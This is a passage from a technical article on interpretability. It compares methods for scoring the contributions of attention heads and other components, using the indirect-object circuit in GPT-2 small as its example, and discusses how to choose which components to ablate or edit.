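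The harder objection is that there is no natural way to divide an interaction's effect among the components involved. C and D produce 3 units together and nothing separately, and no experiment on the model can show how much of the 3 belongs to C. Trying to find C's share is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Splitting the 3 units equally treats C and D alike, but it is a convention.

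Analysts may also have to give up completeness when they summarize many prompts. A component that scores +2 on one prompt and −2 on another averages 0, which makes it look irrelevant. The root mean square of its scores is 2, which shows that it matters, but the components' root mean squares do not add up to the average output.

An auditor who publishes percentages should still insist on a complete method, because percentages of an undefined total mean nothing.

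### What complete scores can fail to reveal

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from input-feature scores when the scoring method is both complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. Linearity extends the additivity axiom to weighted sums of models.

The theorem has two main conditions. The class of models must include functions with many bends, as the class of neural networks easily does, and the baseline must include values outside the range the analyst is asking about. When the theorem applies, there are some models in the class for which a test based on the scores is no better than random guessing at inferring the model's behavior.

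For example, suppose a model has one input, set to 5, with a baseline of 0, and the analyst wants to know whether a slightly larger input would raise the output.

| Input | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first model | 0 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Output of the second model | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Any complete method must give the input a score of 3 in both models, since the output rises from 0 to 3 in both. But a larger input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Suppose a test returns "raises" with probability p when given a score of 3. The test is correct with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second, so the two probabilities sum to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because the analyst can add the same function of the other inputs to both models.

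This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist, but not how often training produces them. Dropping completeness would not help, because the removal effect in this example is also 3 for both models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to solve it. Here, one run with an input of 6 would answer the question.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that it is unsurprising for additive scores to fail on very complicated functions, and proves a different impossibility result for extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features, which supports reporting a joint effect as a property of the group.

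How far the 2024 theorem applies to components depends on what an auditor wants to know. Let the input in the example stand for the strength of a head's activation, with 0 as its absent state and 5 as its normal value. A complete score can't tell the auditor whether strengthening the head would raise the output. But if the auditor wants to know what ablating the head would do, the score of 3 is correct, because the question is about the baseline and the theorem's second condition fails. Complete scores are wrong about ablations only when several components interact, as in the OR and AND machines. The theorem is therefore a better argument against using shares to plan changes in a component's strength than against using them to plan ablations. The theorem also concerns input features, so an auditor would have to check whether the layers after a particular head are nonlinear enough for the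 problem to arise.

### Scores for pairs of components

The alternative to dividing a joint effect is to list it separately. MacLeod and colleagues argue for this because an interaction is a different kind of fact from a single contribution. For example, replacing any one word in a long French sentence with an English word barely changes a classifier's confidence that the text is French, so no single word seems to matter. They also suggest using interactions to monitor deployed models, because an analyst may not know whether to worry about a slight shift in scores, whereas a new interaction between components would be a qualitative change.

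The usual way to report interactions is a pairwise index. For two parts A and B and a set C of other active parts, the analyst computes:

joint effect given C = v(C with A and B) − v(C with A) − v(C with B) + v(C)

The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over all sets C, giving equal total weight to each size of C. Analysts usually read a positive result as mutual dependence and a negative one as redundancy. In the five-part example, where only pairs interact, the index for each pair equals that pair's interaction term, so it describes the model correctly.

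Pairwise indices are less reliable when three or more parts interact. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for their odd-number machine (three-way XOR). When absent inputs take random values, the machine's whole effect lies in the interaction term for all three inputs. If all three inputs are 1, the output rises from a baseline of 1/2 to 1, so the interaction term is 1/2.

| Index | Score of each pair | Sum over the three pairs |
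|---|---|---|
| Each pair's own interaction term | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor index, stopping at pairs | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The first row shows none of the effect. The Shapley–Taylor index gives the same zeros for pairs if the analyst also computes it for trios, but divides the trio's term equally among the pairs if the analyst stops there. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of the trio's term, so the pairs' scores add up to 3/4 for an increase of 1/2, which is double counting among pairs. If the machine's answer is 0 instead of 1, all the nonzero scores become negative, and an analyst would read the same mutual dependence as redundancy.

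Aghilar and colleagues limit their proof to machines in which all the interaction involves at least three parts. Pairwise indices can still work well when pairs account for most of the interaction.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic effects

Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a profile. The analyst adds a component to every combination of the others, records the gain each time, and keeps three numbers: the lowest gain, the highest gain, and the gain when no other listed component is active. The profile is then:

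- unique effect = lowest gain
- redundant effect = gain alone − lowest gain
- synergistic effect = highest gain − gain alone

The paper measures gains as reductions in the model's loss. Applied directly to the output of the five-part example, the method gives these profiles:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Redundant | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

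The profiles correctly separate the redundant pair, the dependent pair and the independent part, but they are not shares. Each column sums to that part's highest gain, and the highest gains sum to 15.5 for an output of 10. The profile of A also does not show which part A is redundant with, so the analyst needs pair scores too.

#### Ten heads in GPT-2 small

The paper applies the method to ten heads from the circuit for the "Mary" sentences. Ten heads have 1,024 combinations, few enough to test them all. The researchers replaced absent heads with their averages and measured the logit difference on 30 prompts, then repeated the experiment with four more samples of prompts. The whole run took about 21 minutes on one ordinary processor. The table shows six of the heads, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

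| Head | Function | Gain alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the name | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 9.6 | Copies the name | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| 10.0 | Copies the name | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 8.6 | Steers the copying heads | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 5.5 | Detects repetition | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 |
| 4.11 | Tracks the previous token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

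In Aghilar and colleagues' formula, the gain alone is the loss with all ten heads ablated minus the loss with only one head active. It therefore measures the effect of restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated. The paper describes it as the ordinary activation patching score for one head, which many readers would take to mean the effect of removing that head.

This changes how to read their main finding, that activation patching barely detects heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 even though they contribute strongly in combination. Restoration always misses parts that work only with others, but removing one of these heads from the intact model might have revealed it. That removal effect is another of the 512 gains measured for each head, so it lies between the lowest and the highest, but the paper does not list it separately.

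The label "redundant" can also mislead. Head 9.6 has a redundant effect of 1.37 because adding it to the least favorable combination lowers the logit difference by 1.21. The paper links this to backup behavior, but 9.6 is one of the circuit's three main copying heads, and it may instead be copying the wrong name because the least favorable combination lacks the steering heads. The eraser from the discussion of self-repair duplicates nothing, but it has a redundant effect of 0.7 because it adds nothing alone and subtracts 0.7 when the first component is active.

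The same runs also gave each pair of heads scores for synergy and redundancy, based on the pair's largest positive and largest negative joint effects across all combinations of the other heads. The clearest dependence was between the head that detects repetition and the steering heads, with an average synergy of 0.38 and almost no redundancy. Heads 5.5 and 3.0, which both help detect repeated names, had a redundancy of 0.23 and no synergy. The paper describes pairs of heads with the same function as mostly redundant, but its figures for the ten heads show more synergy than redundancy. For pairs of copying heads, synergy averaged 0.27 and redundancy 0.17. For pairs of steering heads, the averages were 0.20 and 0.04.

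The profiles also depend on the list of components. When the researchers extended the analysis to all 26 heads of the circuit, restoring a head alone meant restoring it without 25 others instead of nine. The gain from doing so fell from 0.47 to 0.02 for head 8.6 and from 0.15 to −0.30 for head 9.6.

Each profile relies on extreme values, so it can reflect one unusual combination. Aghilar and colleagues prove that if every measured loss is within ε of its true value, the unique effect is within 2ε of its true value and the other two are within 4ε. That guarantee requires measuring every combination, and 26 heads have about 67 million combinations. An analyst who measures only a sample may miss the least favorable combination and overstate the unique effect.

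The method estimates redundant effects poorly, even on artificial data where the true roles are known. In a test with eight features, the correlation between estimated effects and true roles was 0.98 for unique effects and 0.85 for synergistic effects, but only 0.19 for redundant effects, where it also varied widely between runs. An auditor who mainly wants to find backups therefore has reason to prefer a method designed for that purpose.

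### Measuring again after a removal

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which measures every other component again once a known set is gone, takes far fewer runs than a full profile. Its score for a candidate is:

score = size of its effect after removing the known set − size of its effect in the intact model

The size is the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. A change that shifts all logits equally counts as zero, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

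This score separates a backup from an eraser, which a single interaction term cannot do. The earlier pair of examples shows this when size is the squared change in the one measured output. Removing the backup has no effect in the intact model but lowers the output by 0.7 once the first component is gone, so its score is 0.49 − 0 = 0.49. Removing the eraser raises the output by 0.7 in the intact model but has no effect once the first component is gone, so its score is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49.

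The paper's proof that measurements on the intact model can miss a backup uses a similarly small example. Let q be 1 when the known set is present and 0 when it is absent, and let b be the activation of a backup:

output = q + (1 − q) × b

Both b and an irrelevant component n have an activation of 1. When q is 1, the term containing b is zero, so removing b changes nothing and the output's gradient with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n, which does not appear in the formula. Any score from the intact model must therefore be the same for both. When q is 0, removing b lowers the output by 1, while removing n still has no effect.

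Real backups are rarely this dormant, so the intact model contains some evidence of them. On GPT-2 small's name task, the AUC (the probability of ranking a random backup above a random other head) was 0.665 for the best intact-model score and 0.941 for the conditional one. Most of the improvement came from comparing the model before and after the removal. Using the same measure only after the removal gave 0.758, because heads that had been important all along also scored highly. A version that measured the change in each head's direct contribution to the two competing names reached 0.971, but the analyst had to know those names in advance.

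Only eight of the 141 candidate heads are known backups, so AUC can be high even when there are many false positives near the top of the list. Average precision, which is more sensitive to such errors, was 0.557 for the conditional score and 0.098 for the best intact-model score. The eight highest-scoring heads still did much of the compensating. When the researchers removed the main copying heads and froze these eight at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 when they froze eight random heads instead.

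Results outside this circuit were weaker. The score correlated positively with independently measured compensation in 11 of 12 tests covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Heads chosen by the method completed a circuit better than random heads in all eight other models, but better than the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

The theorem also doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence. A score based on which heads are active together reached an AUC of 0.93 without removing anything. But the effect of removing the heads it selected was a much poorer match for the effect of removing the known backups, so co-activation may be more useful for suggesting candidates than for confirming them.

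### When a plain sum is close enough

Joint reporting is unnecessary if components barely interact. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found a case that looks close to additive. They studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse earlier words that do not answer the current question. For example, "Tokyo" becomes more likely after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They searched Llama-3.1-8B for heads whose ablation restored the model's preference for the right answer over the distracting one.

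They divided the heads into three non-overlapping groups: those that help across many kinds of relation, those specific to a family of relations, and those specific to one relation. They then ablated different combinations of the groups and modelled the change in the logit difference as a sum of one contribution from each group. The fitted contributions were 2.94, 1.01 and 1.16. The sum explained 57.2% of the variation, and adding every possible interaction between the groups raised this only to 57.8%.

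The unexplained 42% comes from differences between prompts and relations, not from missing interactions, because a formula with all the interactions already fits the average for every combination of groups. Zheng and Shi also report a correlation of 0.995 between the two formulas' predictions, but for ordinary regressions on the same data, this follows from the two percentages and adds no further evidence.

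The interactions may not be negligible, even though the improvement is small. If all eight combinations appeared equally often in the data, an interaction of about 0.7 between two groups would be enough to produce that improvement, and 0.7 is more than half the effect of either of the two smaller groups. An auditor who wants to know the effect of ablating two groups together should therefore ask for the interaction terms as well as the percentage of variation they explain.

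The result also does not measure interactions inside each group. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked heads from the search across all relations reversed 21% of the damage done by the distractor, ablating 40 reversed 72%, and ablating 80 reversed 146%. If the heads acted independently and the ranking followed their individual effects, the first 20 would have contributed more than the next 20. They contributed less, so either the ranking is poor or the heads depend on each other.

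Evidence about input words is also mixed. *Attention Mechanisms Don’t Learn Additive Models* proves that transformers cannot represent the additive models on which many attribution methods rely. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied models that choose among options described in text. Forcing such a model to add up separate contributions lowered its accuracy by about 30 percentage points, but for short inputs, single words and pairs were enough to explain its decisions. Neither result transfers directly to heads, which add their outputs to the residual stream even though later components may respond nonlinearly.

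An auditor can test whether effects add up for each group of components. The subject-verb task is a better candidate for a plain sum than the name task, because its removal and restoration rankings nearly matched.

### The cost of reporting joint effects

The number of runs depends on which joint effects an auditor wants to know.

| Question, for the heads of GPT-2 small | Sets of heads to test |
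|---|---|
| What does each head do when removed alone? | 145, including the intact model |
| Which heads compensate for three removed heads? | 284 |
| How does every pair interact? | 10,441 |
| What is the full profile of ten chosen heads? | 1,024 |
| What is the full profile of 26 chosen heads? | About 67 million |

Conditional co-ablation, in the second row, takes about six seconds on one GPU with 48 prompts. It needs little compute because it compares only two states. Testing every pair of the model's 32,491 connections would require about 528 million joint ablations.

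Joint effects are also more sensitive to measurement error. A pair's term combines four outputs, and a trio's combines eight. If a closed model rounds its probabilities to two decimals, each output can be off by up to 0.005, so the pair's term can be off by up to 0.02 and the trio's by up to 0.04. Brom and Weigang found that interaction indices could still detect redundant words despite such rounding, but no method they tested gave reliable error ranges for the effect of a single word.

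Readability may be the larger obstacle. Aghilar and colleagues' analysis of 26 heads produced 1,001 numbers, which few readers could check. A practical report would list the single effects, the largest joint effects, and one figure for everything else. In the five-part example, the five nonzero interaction terms would be enough. They sum to 10, so a list of undivided effects can be complete without assigning any interaction to one component.

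The number of interaction terms in the list can depend on whether the analyst starts with every part absent or with the model intact. Suppose any one of ten parts is enough to produce 1 unit of output. Starting with all ten absent gives 1,023 terms, each +1 or −1. Starting with the intact model and measuring how much the output falls gives only one, because the output doesn't change until all ten parts are removed. If all ten parts are necessary, the counts are reversed. An auditor can therefore shorten a report by describing redundant groups by what happens when they are removed, and groups whose parts are all necessary by what happens when they are restored.

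## The same circuit scored by each method: name prediction in GPT-2

Invented examples show how scoring methods can disagree, but not how much their scores differ for a trained model. GPT-2 small's circuit for the "Mary" sentences is a good test because researchers have removed its heads one at a time, in groups and all at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider this circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model.

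### The task and the 26 heads

Researchers call the task indirect object identification. The first clause of each sentence names two people, the second repeats one of them, and the model has to predict the other, who receives something. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of the sentences. The correct name's probability averaged 49%.

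In their account, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Seven groups of heads carry out these steps. The functions in the table refer to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Group | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, just after the first "John", which name came before |
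| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by using the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads (steering heads) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the copying heads away from "John" |
| Name movers (copying or primary heads) | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
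| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to, usually "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over some of the copying if the primary heads are missing |

To check that the primary heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for different names through each head's weights. The input name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative heads scored 98% on the same test with the sign of their output reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the loss from its mistakes during training.

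Some of the circuit's information combines almost additively. The steering heads send two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced these signals separately and together, and found that a simple sum fits the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 in its normal form and −1 when it points to the other person. The name signal is 0 when it carries an unrelated name. The formula's average error was 7% of the normal logit difference.

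GPT-2 small could still do the task after losing any one of the 11 MLP blocks that follow the first, but not after losing all 11. An audit that removed one block at a time would therefore miss that the model needs these blocks as a group.

### Dividing credit between primary and backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups by removing all three primary heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for the heads that now had the largest direct effects on the output, and kept the eight that had effects above 2% and didn't belong to another group. They describe the 2% cutoff as arbitrary.

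*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides the measurements for comparing scoring methods on these two groups. It uses 96 prompts from one sentence template and repeats the experiment with four random seeds. It removes heads by replacing their outputs with zeros, while all other heads run normally.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57 | 0 |
| Three primary heads | 2.29 | 0.28 |
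| Eight backup heads | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| Both groups | 1.27 | 1.30 |

The two groups together are therefore responsible for 1.30 units. The paper does not divide this total between them, but its rounded averages are enough to calculate what each method would assign. For example, restoring the primary heads while the backups are absent raises the logit difference from 1.27 to 2.27, a gain of 1.00.

| Method | Primary heads | Backup heads | Sum |
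|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of one group | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Restoration of one group, with the other absent | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.30 |
| Primary heads switched on before backups | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Direct contribution to the logits | 2.52 | 0.57 | 3.09 |

The effects of removing each group separately sum to less than half of the joint effect, while the effects of restoring each group separately sum to one and a half times the joint effect. The two sums differ because of an interaction term of −0.72. Removing the 11 heads one at a time barely reduces the shortfall, since their individual effects sum to only 0.67. Effects in a random set of the same number of heads were approximately additive, so the shortfall is specific to these heads.

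The Shapley value divides the 1.30 almost equally between the two groups, with shares of 0.64 and 0.66. That gap is too small to rank the groups, since the logit difference varied by about 0.1 between seeds. The shares per head are less equal, averaging 0.21 for a primary head and 0.08 for a backup.

Direct logit attribution gives a very different answer, with the primary heads making 82% of the two groups' combined contribution. Its scores add up to the whole logit difference of 2.57, rather than to the 1.30 units lost when both groups are removed. The remaining 133 heads contribute −0.77 to that total, and everything else in the model contributes about 0.26.

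An auditor who wants to know which heads wrote "Mary" in the normal run should therefore name the primary heads. But someone asking how much the answer depends on having either group available has no reason to rank one above the other. Switching the primary heads on first gives them 77% of the 1.30, close to their share of the direct contributions, but the architecture doesn't fully justify that order because two of the backups are in layer 9, the same layer as two of the primary heads.

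### What makes up for the missing heads

The same experiment shows how the heads' direct contributions change once the primary heads are gone.

| Heads | Before removal | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The backups provide slightly less than half of the compensation. Much of the rest probably comes from the negative heads. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, both negative heads pushed against the right name less after the removal, and head 10.7 began to support it.

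*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains why. The negative heads respond to names that earlier heads have begun to write. When the researchers replaced the copying heads' signal with one from a sentence about other people, the negative heads no longer singled out "Mary". The difference between their attention to "Mary" and to the first "John" fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal from heads 9.6 and 9.9 and measured how other heads responded. The slope for 10.7 was −0.886, seven times as large as the next largest and more than three times the combined slopes of the six backups in layers 10 and 11. Two of those backups, 10.1 and 10.6, had no measurable response. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes a separate test that removed the primary, backup and negative heads as groups, using 128 pairs of names in several sentence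 forms. In that test too, the backups mattered more without the primary heads, but the largest interaction was between the primary and negative heads.

The backups themselves are a mixed group. Wang and colleagues noted that four attend to names much as the primary heads do, two copy both names equally, and the other two attend mainly to "John". Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each backup's removal effect changes when the primary heads are absent:

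- **Little change.** For 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which all resemble primary heads, the effect changes by less than 0.02.
- **Growth.** The effect of 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31.
- **Reversal.** Head 11.2 attends mainly to "John" and normally hurts performance, with an effect of −0.36. Without the primary heads, its effect is +0.24.

Heads 10.2 and 11.2 together account for about 80% of the total change across the eight backups. Head 10.7 changes more than all eight combined, from −1.25 to +0.27.

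The architecture explains part of this pattern. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 read the residual stream before any primary head writes to it, so removing the primary heads cannot change what 9.0 and 9.7 write, only how much their output matters later in the model.

Even the backups that do respond are already active before the primary heads are removed. After removing the primary heads, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that freezing all eight backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.57, while removing the backups instead lowered it by 1.02. The remaining 0.45 therefore comes from what the backups write even when the primary heads are working.

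The backup heads also respond gradually. As the researchers turned the primary heads down in four equal steps, the average effect of removing a backup head rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These nearly equal increases support Ahmad and colleagues' view that later heads respond in proportion to the change in their input, rather than switching on when something breaks.

Much of the compensation comes from a head that stops opposing the answer, and some of the heads most similar to the primary ones barely respond when the primary heads are removed. An auditor who reads "backup" as "spare copy" would therefore misunderstand most of the compensation.

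### Scores for single heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. To score a head, they replaced its activation with its value on a sentence that used the same template but three unrelated names. Their scores are not directly comparable with those in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which come from zero ablation and different prompts.

The last column below is the average of each head's restoration and removal effects. This average is the head's Shapley value when the only other player is its bypass.

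| Head | Group | Restoration effect | Removal effect | Interaction | Two-player Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Primary | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1.43 |
| 9.6 | Primary | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 0.31 |
| 10.0 | Primary | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 | 0.60 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 | 0.30 |
| 8.6 | Steering | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 0.60 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 0.55 |
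| 10.7 | Negative | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | −1.43 |

Head 9.9 has the largest restoration effect in the model, but removing it lowers performance by only about a ninth as much. Its Shapley value of 1.43 isn't close to either measurement. The removal effect is even more misleading for head 9.6, which copies the right name. Removing it improves the model's performance, so an auditor who relied on removal effects would classify it as harmful.

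Heads 10.0 and 8.6 also have the same Shapley value, 0.60, despite their different roles. Restoring 10.0 alone adds 0.82, while restoring 8.6 alone doesn't help. But removing 8.6 does three times as much damage as removing 10.0. Head 10.0 is a copying head with partial substitutes, and 8.6 is a steering head whose effect depends almost entirely on other heads.

The term "restoration effect" can refer to very different experiments. The ten-head study by Aghilar and colleagues found that head 9.9 had almost no effect when tested alone. In that study, the head recomputed its output without the steering heads on the list, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues pasted in its saved output from a normal run. An auditor who reports a restoration effect should therefore say whether the head recomputed its output or was given a saved one.

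Adding up the heads' scores by group makes the disagreement clearer.

| Group | Number of heads | Sum of restoration effects | Sum of removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 3 | 4.48 | 0.20 |
| Backup | 8 | 1.07 | 0.45 |
| Negative | 2 | −2.46 | −2.08 |
| Steering | 4 | 0.56 | 3.67 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 7 | −0.13 | 2.91 |
| Previous token | 2 | −0.01 | 0.51 |
| All | 26 | 3.51 | 5.66 |

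Restoration credits the heads that write the name, and removal credits the heads that determine which name to write. Removing the whole circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, which is 0.91 less than the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

Part of this excess comes from chains of heads. Removing 8.6 causes a drop of 1.21 and removing 5.5 causes a drop of 1.08, but removing both causes a drop of about 1.79 instead of 2.30, because 8.6 uses information that comes from 5.5. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same kind of overlap in all 36 pairs that combine a steering head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head. Redundancy has the opposite effect, which hides some of the double counting in the total.

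### Which heads each ranking leaves out

Suppose an auditor keeps the 26 highest-scoring heads, the same number as in the published circuit. Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit:

- **Ranking by removal.** The list includes 19 of the circuit's heads. It leaves out the primary head 9.6, four of the eight backups and both negative heads.
- **Ranking by restoration.** The list includes 14. It leaves out eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, as well as the steering head 8.6, the backup 11.2 and both negative heads.

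Head 8.6 ranks first by removal and 133rd by restoration, while head 9.6 ranks second by restoration and 142nd by removal. Either list would have to include nearly every head in the model to contain both.

Running both experiments would find 23 of the 26 heads. They would miss 11.2 and the two negative heads, which are at the bottom of both lists because all three push against the right answer. Ranking heads by the absolute size of the removal effect would put 10.7 first and recover the other two. It would also move 9.6 up to ninth place, although the sign of its score would still be misleading.

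Agreement with the published list is an imperfect test, because Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads with an arbitrary cutoff. Still, most of the omissions are expected, since removal is known to miss redundant heads and restoration is known to miss dependent ones.

### The circuit and the other 118 heads

Removing all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from removing the 26 circuit heads alone. This is because the 118 heads outside the circuit lower the logit difference when the circuit is absent, although they raise it when the circuit is present. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all the heads lowered the logit difference less in 860 of their 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual sentences do not explain the gap.

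Treating the circuit and the other heads as two players gives these scores:

| Method | Circuit | Other heads | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 4.75 | 1.44 | 6.19 |
| Restoration, starting with all heads absent | 2.24 | −1.08 | 1.16 |
| Shapley value | 3.50 | 0.18 | 3.68 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the total effect of 3.68. They give the circuit 95% of the credit and the other heads the remaining 0.18. The other heads matter more than this score suggests, because it averages a helpful effect of 1.44 in one state and a harmful effect of −1.08 in the other. An auditor who used the score to predict the effect of removing these heads would get the size wrong in the first state and the direction wrong in the second.

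The choice of absent state matters here too, because the same list of heads can look much less faithful under one form of ablation than another. In Wang and colleagues' original test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages lowered the logit difference by only 0.46. Their test also removed the circuit's heads at word positions where the circuit does not use them, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues left them running at those positions.

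### How far the results extend

GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have. It is the only model with an independently documented set of backup heads for this task. Comparing its primary and backup heads therefore shows how much scores can differ, but not how much they usually do.

Effect sizes vary between experiments even within this model. Removing the primary heads lowered the logit difference by 5% in Wang and colleagues' test and by 11% in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The latter's method ranked the backups about as well on two other sentence forms, but the shares of the 1.30 units could still differ.

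Averages can also be a poor guide to individual prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 heads, the restoration effect's standard deviation across prompts was larger than its average. An auditor who needs to explain a particular output should measure the heads on the prompt that produced it.

The heads' roles may not carry over to related models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative head in GPT-2 medium that lowers the score of the repeated name, which helps the model instead of hurting it. This head is influenced by a mostly different set of heads than the copying heads are. *Copy Suppression* describes a head in another version of GPT-2 small, trained at Stanford. Removing earlier copying heads made this head oppose the right name less. It paid equal attention to both names, unlike the negative heads in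 the original model.

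## Choosing what to edit and checking the result

After scoring a model's components, an auditor may want to change the model's behavior, often by disabling a few of them. The effect depends on which components the auditor disables together, so the auditor cannot choose them from their individual scores alone.

### Edits to the five-part example

The five-part example has a redundant pair (A and B), a dependent pair (C and D), an independent part (E) and an intact output of 10. The methods score its parts as follows:

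| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Restoration effect | 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value (and Banzhaf value) | 3.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Straight path over the switches | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Gradient at the actual input | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Direct logit attribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose an auditor can disable two or three parts and wants the output to fall as far as possible. The auditor picks the highest-scoring parts and adds up their scores to predict the fall. Direct logit attribution doesn't help here, because its largest score, 5, belongs to the later component that A and B feed.

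| Ranking | Two parts | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Three parts | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | C, D | 6 | 3 | C, D and A or E | 8 | 5 |
| Restoration effect | A, B | 7.5 | 5 | A, B, E | 9.5 | 7 |
| Shapley value | A, E | 5.25 | 4 | A, B, E | 7 | 7 |
| Straight path | A and B or E | 5 | 5 or 4 | A, B, E | 7 | 7 |
| Gradient at the actual input | C, D | 6 | 3 | C, D, E | 8 | 5 |
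| Best possible choice | A and B, among others | | 5 | A, B and C or D | | 8 |

Removal effects are exact for removing one part, but the two parts with the largest removal effects, C and D, are one of the worst pairs to remove. Removing C eliminates the 3 units that C and D produce together, so also removing D has no further effect. None of the rankings gives the best three parts to remove.

The interaction terms give the actual fall for any set R of removed parts:

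fall = sum of d(T) over all sets T with at least one member in R

This holds because a term remains in the output only if all its members are still active, so removing one or more of a joint term's members removes that term once. For A and E, the fall is 4.5 − 2.5 + 2 = 4. Adding the Shapley values of A and E predicts 5.25, because A's value includes only half of the −2.5 and the other half is assigned to B, which stays. The prediction for removing A, B and E is exact because that edit removes both members of one interacting pair and neither member of the other.

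To disable a behavior, an auditor needs to remove only one member of an AND group but every member of an OR group. In the example, removing C is enough for C and D, but the auditor must still remove both A and B. To restore a behavior, the auditor needs to restore only one member of an OR group but every member of an AND group.

Measuring the effects again after each removal often leads to a good set. The auditor first removes C, which lowers the output by 3. D's removal effect then drops to 0, and A and E tie for the largest at 2. If the auditor removes A next, B's effect rises from 0.5 to 3, and removing B brings the total reduction to 8. If the auditor removes E instead, the total after three removals is only 7. This search also misses perfect substitutes, which restoration effects would reveal.

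### Locating a behavior and rewriting it

Besides disabling a component, an auditor may want to replace a fact or train a new response. Scores are a less reliable guide to where these other edits will work.

Early methods for editing facts were based on the assumption that a fact is best changed where the model stores it. One of them, ROME, rewrites a fact by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. Its developers chose the layer by causal tracing, a restoration experiment that adds noise to the subject's name, restores the activations of a few layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

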